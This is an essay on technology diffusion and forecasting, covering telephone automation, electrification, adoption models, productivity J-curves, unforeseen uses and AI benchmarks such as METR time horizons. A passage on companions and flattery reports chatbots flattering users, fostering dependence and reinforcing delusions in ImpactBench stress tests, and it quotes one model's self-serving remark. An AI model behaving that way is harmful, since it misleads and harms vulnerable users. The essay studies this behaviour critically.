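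The sixty-year tail had more to do with the size of towns. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 2 million for 2,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Operators therefore became very expensive in large cities, where machines saved the most. By 1940 at least part of the service was automatic in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Even so, a few small independent companies had adopted Strowger's switch early because they couldn't easily staff a rural exchange around the clock.

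AT&T may have been able to automate slowly because it was a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged it to buy machines, since it could use the expense to justify higher prices. They also point out that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. Those comparisons are limited evidence because state organisations ran the telephones in both countries, and nobody knows how quickly a competitive industry would have automated.

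### Learning, infrastructure and rules

AT&T also had to learn how to use the switches. In 1904 its engineers studied automatic exchanges that independent companies were running in several cities, including Chicago and Dayton, and it later bought some of these companies. Feigenbaum and Gross think the company learned most from its own installations. It eventually had a standard procedure for converting a town, so later exchanges avoided some of the early mistakes. Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate how many years learning added to the delay, which would be difficult because the machines were improving at the same time.

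Other delays came from outside the firms that wanted to adopt the technology. A factory that bought its electricity needed a power company that could supply it cheaply. David and Wright report that factory electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when the rates charged by utilities fell substantially in real terms and central power stations overtook factories' own generators in capacity. Costs fell because power stations got larger and transmission lines got longer, and because utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, which made regional networks easier to finance. Factory owners could do very little to speed up these changes, and nobody could have predicted their timing by measuring an electric motor.

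### Contagion and thresholds

The share of people or firms using a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, divides explanations for this pattern into two broad families. In one, each adoption decision depends on what others have done, while in the other, potential users differ and each adopts when the technology suits its circumstances.

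The best-known model in the first family treats adoption as contagion, borrowing from the study of epidemics. People learn about a technology from those who already use it. New adoptions are few at first because there are few users to learn from, and few at the end because there are few non-users left. If Y is the share of users and K is the highest share it will ever reach, then

yearly change in Y = b × Y × (1 − Y/K)

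With b = 0.5 and K = 100%, usage grows by about one percentage point a year when 2% of people use the technology, 12.5 points when half do, and one point again when 98% do. The solution to this equation is the logistic curve:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, b sets the speed and a sets the starting position. The curve reaches half of K when t = −a/b. Griliches fitted such curves to the adoption of hybrid corn in each state and district, which reduced the regional differences to three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it went and where it levelled off.

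Threshold models belong to the second family. If a tractor costs a farmer $400 a year and saves $4 an acre, it pays on farms of more than 100 acres. If wages rise and the saving doubles to $8, the threshold falls to 50 acres. Since most farms are medium-sized, a steadily falling threshold leads a few large farms to adopt first, then many medium ones, and finally the small ones. This also produces an S-curve, even if every farmer knew all about tractors from the start. Clarke used a threshold model to estimate that half of the farmers who should have had tractors in 1929 didn't have them.

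If thresholds explain a delay, a sudden drop in price should produce a sudden rise in adoption, and a forecaster should track cost and performance. If contagion explains it, adoption will take time even if the product is excellent and free. A forecaster can't tell from the adoption curve alone which model is right. Griliches later recalled that he wasn't entirely happy with the logistic, which treats adoption as a function of time alone, and that in an appendix to his thesis he had explored a model in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profit.

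A forecaster can extrapolate an S-curve without knowing its cause. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and about 50% in 1919. Assume that K is 100% and count years from 1919. At the halfway point a + bt is zero, so a = 0. For 1899,

0.05 = 1 / (1 + e^(20b)), so b = ln(19)/20 ≈ 0.147

and for 1929,

Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.147 × 10)) ≈ 0.81.

The observed figure was nearly 80%. The numbers come from slightly different series, and the 1899 figure is actually "less than 5%", so part of the agreement is luck. But Devine's figures of 25% for 1909 and 53% for 1919 give a forecast of 79% for 1929, and his actual figure is 78%.

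A second check is AT&T's telephone network, which was 32% dial in 1930 and 60% in 1940. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 99% in 1976, two years before the last exchange switched to dial. By contrast, the forecast at congressional hearings in 1940 was that the service would be completely mechanised "in a few years".

Extrapolation is much less accurate early on. Someone in 1909 who knew that motors had gone from 5% to 25% in ten years would have predicted 68% for 1919 and 93% for 1929, about 15 points too high both times. Before 1899 there was hardly any curve to extrapolate. An engineer in 1885 could measure a motor's power and efficiency very precisely, but could not have calculated b from those measurements.

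### Whether the lags have shortened

Griliches studied one crop in one country, while *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in the lags, and differences between countries for 18%. Newer technologies arrived faster, a trend that began long before computers or post-war globalisation.

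Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. A selection of their averages:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
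| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across the whole sample, a technology's lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year newer it is, so the lag halves roughly every 62 years. Fink and colleagues summarise the change as a fall from a 50-year lag before 1950 to a 15-year lag after 2000.

The lags have almost certainly shortened, but probably by less than these figures suggest. The data end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 couldn't show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that hadn't yet adopted it are left out of the average. The mobile figures also count people who live within reach of a network, even if they don't own a phone. Solar power and electric cars don't fit the trend, which suggests that a technology's date of invention matters less than the other things it depends on.

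Even after developing economies adopt a technology, they use it on average about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. For technologies invented before 1990, this gap widened over time even as adoption lags converged. Comin and Hobijn add that S-curves fit poorly once the data include how much each adopter uses a technology, because use can keep growing long after nearly everyone has it. A logistic forecast may therefore predict the number of users quite well but the effect on output poorly.

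### The productivity J-curve

Part of the apparent delay may come from how productivity is measured. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, contrasts rapid progress in image recognition with productivity growth that slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in a paper of the same title, argue that official figures understate productivity growth while firms are preparing to use a new technology.

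Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to train staff, redesign processes and write software. This work is an investment that pays off later, but national accounts mostly leave it out. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. If five of them move to redesigning its operations, output falls to 95 units. The firm still employs 100 people, so its measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the redesign is an investment equivalent to the five missing units.

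A year later the redesign is finished and the five workers return. The improved operations add one unit a year, so output rises from 95 to 101 and measured productivity jumps by more than 6%. This time the accounts overstate the gain, because they leave out the earlier investment that helped to produce it. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises above zero, somewhat like a letter J. The error is largest when investment surges. If the firm had always kept five workers on redesign, the missing investment would be about the same every year and would barely affect the growth rate.

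Economists can't observe this hidden investment, so they infer it from share prices. If an extra dollar of software raises a company's market value by three dollars, they assume that the other two dollars represent training and reorganisation that came with the software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this method to count the intangible investment connected with computer hardware and software, and estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

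*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed companies in five countries, using data from 2006 to 2020. For the United States, correcting for software alone raised estimated yearly productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points above the official figures. Correcting for research and organisational change as well raised it by up to 1.6 points. The corrections were much smaller for France, Germany, Britain and Japan. The researchers suggest that European and Japanese firms bought American software and avoided expensive reorganisation. If so, those firms may also have missed the later gains.

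These estimates depend on share prices, so if investors value a software company highly because it has little competition, the method counts its expected monopoly profits as hidden investment. The data are also rough, because Bounfour and colleagues had no software figures for individual firms and assigned them from industry averages. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys relied less on the stock market. They used records of transactions between Belgian businesses to measure spending on things like software, design and training, and found a J-curve within firms.

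The J-curve makes early productivity figures harder to interpret. We'd expect a dip whether firms were investing wisely in a powerful technology or wasting their money. Only the later rise distinguishes the two, and by then a forecast is much less useful.

### How much of the delay tests could have tracked

For forecasting, the most useful division is between the time a technology needed to become good and cheap enough and the time that everything else took. Performance tests can follow the first of these. Three of the cases allow a rough split:

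| Technology | Until it was good enough | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | About 30 years, from the early 1900s to the early 1930s | 4–12 years from 10% to 90% in each area |
| Telephone switching | 28 years, 1889–1917 | 61 years, to 1978 |
| Factory electricity | At most 18 years, 1883–1901 | About 20 years until the productivity surge |

The middle column probably overstates how much of the delay came from immature technology. AT&T was adapting its business during those 28 years as well as improving its switches, and Feigenbaum and Gross don't separate the two. For factory electricity, the column ends when engineers were reporting large gains from motors, which may have been good enough well before then. Tractors don't fit the table because they kept improving while farmers were buying them. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, quality, price and wages explain nearly the whole delay,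 so a forecaster who tracked only the machines would have missed the effect of wages. That forecaster would also have had to predict how fast tractors would improve, because that improvement is an input to the model.

The technology's immaturity and price therefore explain most of the delay for hybrid corn and a substantial part for tractors, but no more than a third for telephone switching and no more than half for factory electricity. The share was smaller where adopters had to rebuild more around the technology. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the sample includes only technologies that eventually succeeded.

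The length of the delay also depended on the kind of test. Strowger's invention proved in 1889 that a machine could connect a call, but AT&T did not introduce dial service until thirty years later. In 1917 the company's engineers compared the machines with human operators on speed, accuracy, cost, versatility and customer opinion, and recommended them for large cities. The first installation followed two years later.

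## Uses and side effects that nobody foresaw

In 1917, AT&T's engineers compared automatic switches with human operators. They knew what the switches were for, and because the job already existed, they could time the calls and count the mistakes. Many other inventors have built something that clearly worked without knowing how people would use it.

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg argues that unforeseen uses and side effects are normal. In his view, a working invention shows only that something is technically possible. New uncertainties then appear, mostly economic ones, and people often can't put even rough probabilities on the outcomes. Rosenberg was responding to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that the first successful launch of an invention resolves the big uncertainties and leaves the rest to "mere imitators".

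If Rosenberg is right, better capability tests can't remove all uncertainty about impact, because people write tests for tasks they already have in mind.

### What people expected of five inventions

British inventors developed the steam engine in the eighteenth century to pump water out of mines. Later engineers improved it until it could drive textile mills and ironworks, and then locomotives and ships. In the United States before the Civil War, its main use was transport. Later in the nineteenth century, steam engines also generated electricity, which did many jobs that steam couldn't do directly.

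Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876 as an improvement in telegraphy. Rosenberg reports that Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down a chance to buy the patent for $100,000. He adds that in 1879 it was willing to leave the telephone business if Bell promised to stay out of telegraphs. It had already entered that business by then, so it evidently saw some value in telephones but cared more about telegraphs.

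Guglielmo Marconi expected his radio to carry private messages where no wire could run, such as between a ship and the shore. He thought his customers would be steamship companies, newspapers and navies. When someone first proposed public broadcasting, the only regular use that a future leader of the industry could think of was Sunday sermons.

The patent department at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. This story is unusually well supported, since Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, told it himself in *Science* in 1968. In 1988, the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which sent laser light through glass, carried 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966.

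Before 1950, most people who thought about computers believed the world would need only a handful, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. In 1956 Howard Aiken, who had built some of the earliest computers at Harvard, said that if a machine designed for differential equations also turned out to suit a department store's billing, he would regard this as "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". By then, businesses had been buying electronic computers for several years.

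### Why a working invention reveals so little

Rosenberg's first reason is that inventions start out primitive. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Watson was roughly right about the market for machines like that, but he did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made a similar mistake about the jet engine in 1940. It judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with only slightly more than one for piston engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the committee's estimate was almost 40 times too high. The committee misjudged what the technology would be able to do, and good measurements of its progress might have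 helped it avoid the error without having to imagine a new use.

Measuring an invention is less useful for forecasting its impact when its value depends on something that doesn't exist yet. The first lasers appeared in the early 1960s, but the glass fibre available then wasn't good enough to carry telephone calls. Rosenberg mentions an otherwise excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry that doesn't discuss fibre optics.

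The missing piece can also be very small. Aircraft designers of the 1930s knew that retractable landing gear would reduce drag, but the leather seals in the hydraulic cylinders leaked. According to the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996), the rubber O-ring solved the problem in 1940. Niels Christensen had perfected it while working on car brakes. Anyone assessing retractable landing gear in 1935 would have had to foresee the result of his work on brakes.

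People also tend to judge a new technology by how well it fills gaps in the one it might replace. In the 1830s and 1840s they thought of railways as feeders for canals, useful where the ground was too difficult to dig, and they later saw Marconi's radio as a way to fill the gaps between telegraph wires. Many AI benchmarks have a similar bias, because they compare a model with a person doing a job that already exists. A model's bar exam score can indicate whether it might do some of a lawyer's work, but not whether people who would never have hired a lawyer will start asking it about their leases.

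A technical success can also disappoint. Concorde was a spectacular aircraft, but it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. As Rosenberg puts it, a new technology has to pass an economic test as well as a technical one.

### Complementary inventions and borrowed uses

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg made the dependence on other inventions part of the definition of a general-purpose technology. They called it *innovational complementarity*: a better general-purpose technology makes it more rewarding to invent things in the industries that use it, and those inventions make further improvements to the technology more rewarding in turn. Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, expresses the basic idea in one line:

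V(j, k) > V(j) + V(k)

Here V(j) and V(k) are the values of inventions j and k separately, and V(j, k) is their value together. Suppose a laser is worth 4 alone, glass fibre is worth 6 alone, and the two together are worth 20. A forecaster who assessed each one perfectly and added the results would get 10, half the true value.

Inventors face the same problem. Bresnahan separates technical knowledge, which concerns what a firm itself can make, from *entrepreneurial knowledge*, which concerns what other firms and industries could use or invent. An inventor usually has much more of the first. Bresnahan writes the inventor's expected profit as

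VλK − r

where λ is the share of the value that the inventor keeps, r is the cost of the research, and K stands for what the inventor knows about the chances of success, including the chance that someone else will supply the missing piece.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laser costs 5 to develop and is worth 4 without glass fibre and 20 with it, and that the inventor keeps half of that value. If glass fibre is certain to follow, the expected profit is 20 × 0.5 − 5 = 5. If the inventor gives fibre only a 10% chance, the expected value is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6. The inventor's half is 2.8, so the inventor would expect to lose 2.2. Even this is generous, because it credits the inventor with half of the fibre's value too. The lawyers at Bell Labs may therefore have understood the laser well and still had no reason to think it valuable.

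This kind of ignorance shrinks once a product is on sale. Other firms can examine it, customers can try it, and the inventor can see what they buy. Forecasts of use should therefore improve after release, but much of the improvement will come from watching users rather than testing the product.

People can also find a new use for a technology without inventing anything new. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word *exaptation* in 1982 for a feature that evolved for one purpose, or for none, and later served another. The usual example is feathers, which probably kept animals warm before they were used for flight. *The Economic Implications of Exaptation* (Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman, 2002) applies the idea to technology.

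Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877. A year later he published a list of ten possible uses in order of priority. Taking dictation came first, talking books for the blind second and music fourth. The list also included talking clocks and a way to preserve the last words of the dying. Edison spent ten years trying to sell the machine to offices for dictation, and at one point declared it had no commercial value. Other entrepreneurs added a coin slot and put it in funfairs and seaside resorts. The jukebox, which was not on the list, became its first major use.

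Dew and colleagues conclude that nobody could write a complete list of uses for any device. Designers choose a device for a few of its effects, but it has many others, and which of them matter depends on where people use it. Much of the innovation in plastics after the Second World War, for example, relied on what had been unwanted by-products of oil refining. Doctors first prescribed beta blockers for two heart conditions, but Rosenberg counts more than 20 conditions that they were treating with the drugs by the 1990s.

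Forecasting uses may still be possible. Edison included music among his ten uses for the phonograph, but he misjudged its importance and who would pay for it. A forecaster who had tested several of those uses on the public might have found the right one fairly quickly.

### How far the argument holds

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal, though he says he deliberately chose many of the most important inventions of the twentieth century. The economist Luc Soete, commenting when Rosenberg presented the paper, wondered whether historians pay most attention to the technologies that surprised people. He asked for a full list of major technologies over two centuries, with a stated rule for what counts as major. Without such a list, we know from these cases that large surprises happen, but not how often.

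Soete also doubted that all fields are equally uncertain. Drug research involves a lot of trial and error, whereas chip designers had followed a fairly straightforward path for decades. AI seems to combine the two, since its performance on many tests improves steadily but its uses are much harder to predict.

In several of the cases, somebody did foresee what would happen. David Sarnoff, who later led the radio company RCA, envisioned music and news in every household. Some American developers of the video recorder knew that homes could be a much bigger market than television stations, but Japanese firms were more confident that they could make a recorder cheap enough for home use. Devine's history of factory electrification shows that by 1901 engineers were already describing the gains from electric motors that appeared in national statistics in the 1920s.

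"Nobody foresaw it" often means that the inventor or the leading company didn't. A correct prediction by someone else helps a forecaster only if there was some way to pick it out at the time. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, another commentator on the paper, pointed out that people in the 1950s had plenty of imagination but mostly imagined the wrong things, such as routine space travel. He thought that negative predictions were safer. For example, a biologist can't say which insects will evolve next, but can be sure that a 300-pound one wouldn't survive.

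The word "unforeseen" also covers several different mistakes, and measuring performance helps with some more than others:

| What surprised people | Example | Would measuring performance have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The use | Lasers in telephone networks | Not much, because the use depended on better glass fibre |
| The scale | Computers in business | Partly, because size, cost and reliability were limiting demand |
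| The date | Electric factories | Only a little, because the motors worked long before most factories changed |
| A side effect | AI-written papers overwhelming volunteer moderators | Only together with knowledge of how the moderators worked |

### The flood of papers

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science often post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month.

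arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its announcement of the limit, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew about 10% a year between the first two dates and about 40% a year between the last two. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received roughly 24,700 papers in September 2026, more than 15,000 fewer than it did. AI probably didn't cause all of the difference, since interest in some fields was growing anyway. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

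Writing text was an obvious use of language models, but it had a side effect on arXiv, which had relied on a limit it never needed to write down. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical ceiling on how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it, but AI removed that ceiling. A benchmark of writing ability could not have revealed this problem, but someone who knew how arXiv worked might have predicted it by asking what would happen if papers became easy to write. The same question applies to anything that relies on writing being slow, such as job applications or public consultations.

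arXiv had tried milder measures first. Gault (2026), a reporter for the news site 404 Media, describes how it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one in January, and announced one-year bans for AI "slop" in May. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told him that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time.

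Submissions to arXiv kept growing in the first month of the limit, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't contradict Dietterich, because a small group can take up much of the moderators' time without writing most of the papers. But it suggests that the increase now comes from many people, each of whom can stay within the limit.

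Whether the flood of submissions is harmful depends partly on what the papers contain. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, argues that researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that this is still human science. On this view, arXiv is holding research back to the speed of its volunteers. But arXiv's moderators report more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more researchers splitting one study into several papers. Both could be right, and submission counts don't measure how much of the extra output is worth reading.

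### Companions and flattery

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples of social effects that surprised most observers. One is how many people use chatbots as companions. The other is the harm from *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In the most alarming cases, known informally as "AI psychosis", a chatbot appears to reinforce a user's delusions. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that election manipulation and other risks that many people thought imminent have not materialised.

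The harm was only partly a surprise. In a footnote to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many people, including themselves, had warned about addiction and other mental-health problems by analogy with social media. People didn't foresee the particular form the harm would take, and a developer who expects "mental-health risks" in general doesn't yet know which behaviour to test for. The essay gives no figures for how many people have AI companions or suffer harm from them, so it is better evidence that observers were surprised than that the effects are large.

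The usual capability tests are also poorly suited to measuring sycophancy. A chatbot that praises a user's bad business plan may be able to find the flaws in it. A test that asks for the flaws would measure that ability, but the harm depends on what the chatbot does when the user plainly wants encouragement.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this kind of behaviour directly. It breaks 26 sets of criteria, some from existing benchmarks and some from outside experts, into 809 specific behaviours, such as encouraging a user to reflect or using pet names. One AI model played a teenager or an adult and talked with the model under test for up to six turns, often pushing it towards bad behaviour. Another model then judged whether the behaviour being tested had occurred. Ten models went through 48,540 of these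 conversations.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. They did especially badly on some criteria related to companionship. Each criterion had 60 conversations across the ten models, and the pass rates imply that the models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking or come back in just one, and avoided excessive flattery in 22. When a simulated user complained about a sister's unhelpful advice, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

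These rates come from stress tests, so they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour. The scoring was also imperfect. The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The experts also thought the sample conversations properly tested the intended behaviour in only 20 of 33 assessments.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call capability "a poor proxy for human impact", arguing that models with similar capability scores can behave differently and so affect people differently. Their results offer some indirect support. The ten models' scores spanned 15.9 percentage points for helpful behaviour and 38.6 points for avoiding harm. Grok 4.6 scored only 2.7 points higher than Qwen3.8 27B on helpful behaviour but 13.8 points higher on avoiding harm, so comparing the two on helpfulness alone would miss most of the difference.

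But helpfulness in these conversations isn't the same as capability, and the study doesn't compare its results with any capability scores, relying instead on earlier research for that part of the claim. Some of its figures suggest that capability could be a reasonable guide. The more helpful models also tended to avoid more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. All four models with openly available weights were in the bottom half on avoiding harm. A general difference in quality, which ordinary benchmarks might also detect, could produce this pattern. Plotting the ten models' capability scores against their harm scores would be an easy check.

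Finding out what happens to users would be much harder. ImpactBench measures how models behave, and its developers say that when a model passes a test of support for independence, this doesn't show that anyone becomes more independent. Six-turn conversations are also too short to reveal dependence that develops over months. Outside experts can propose new behaviours to test, but someone has to think of a harm, or notice it in real users, before the benchmark can include it.

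## From a test score to useful work

Tests of useful work are easier to design than tests for unforeseen harms, because people already do the work and researchers can time them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used such timings to build the best-known measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability.

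An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an employee does in a day.

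### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer program can grade. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

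Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

When p is 80%, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives

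t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/β).

In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.565. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 99% horizon of about half a minute.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require a set of tasks with almost no errors, according to a January 2026 note from METR. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The half-minute figure is therefore only an extrapolation, but it shows how much requiring higher reliability can shorten the horizon.

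When a model has a 50% chance of success, its failures aren't spread evenly across tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% they would expect if each attempt were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, but a firm that learns which tasks a model can do may get work from it that is much more reliable than its average success rate.

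### The November 2026 results

By early 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 took humans eight hours or more, according to a METR announcement from January 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

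*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from a new test set with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now have horizons of about one working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. In January Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

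The new set also includes more open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

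One likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers immediately. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Two tasks from AI research can't establish how good models' judgment is in medicine or management. But feedback is also slow and uncertain in a lot of well-paid work, and the 3.6-month doubling time may not apply there.

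### How firm the numbers are

The trend in time horizons is much more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

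The horizons themselves moved a good deal:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Requiring 80% success instead of 50% (GPT-5) | 5.5 times shorter |
| Fixing a modelling mistake, as METR did in March 2026 | Up to 20% shorter for recent models |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer |
| Assuming a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

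ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, METR would have underestimated how long those tasks take relative to the easier ones, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the published one.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined another assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models the two methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.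 But they warn that there could be another flat stretch among longer tasks, in which case a jump from a week to ten weeks might reflect only a modest improvement.

Their larger concern is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. They suggest checking whether the tasks represent real ones, whether a single number can capture difficulty, whether human time means the same thing for every task, whether human time predicts which tasks a model will complete, and whether equal jumps mean equal gains. They analyse only the last two and assume the rest hold. Human time predicts success well overall on METR's tasks, but they cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found it predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This is a serious problem for applying METR's horizons to the wider economy. If an accountant's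 two-hour tasks vary enormously in how hard they are for AI, we can't tell much from a two-hour horizon about how many of them a model can do.

### Tests closer to paid work

Some researchers have built tests directly from paid work. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

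The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025 the best AI agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

Two tests of paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, produced headline scores within about a month of each other that differed by a factor of almost twenty. Both sets of scores are too old to describe current models, but the contrast is still informative. GDPval supplies the instructions and background files for a well-defined piece of work. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects, and the finished product can fail because of one corrupted file or a door in the wrong place. People could have cited either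 score as the share of professional work that AI could do.

Tests like these may also add less information to ordinary benchmarks than their names suggest. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed scores from a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks. Four were "economic" benchmarks, including GDPval, and the others covered areas such as academic knowledge and scientific coding. Zhu used factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying abilities could explain a set of scores. Among the 96 model configurations with complete scores, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. They correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

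Benchmark scores can correlate highly because newer models are better at everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor, and adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. Even after this adjustment, the economic benchmarks didn't separate from the other benchmarks.

A second test gave a partly different result. Zhu predicted each economic score from the other eleven benchmarks and found that three factors worked slightly better than one. The improvement was about 4% of the variation in scores, and under some statistical methods one factor worked better. Three factors also better predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the improvement wasn't specific to the economic scores.

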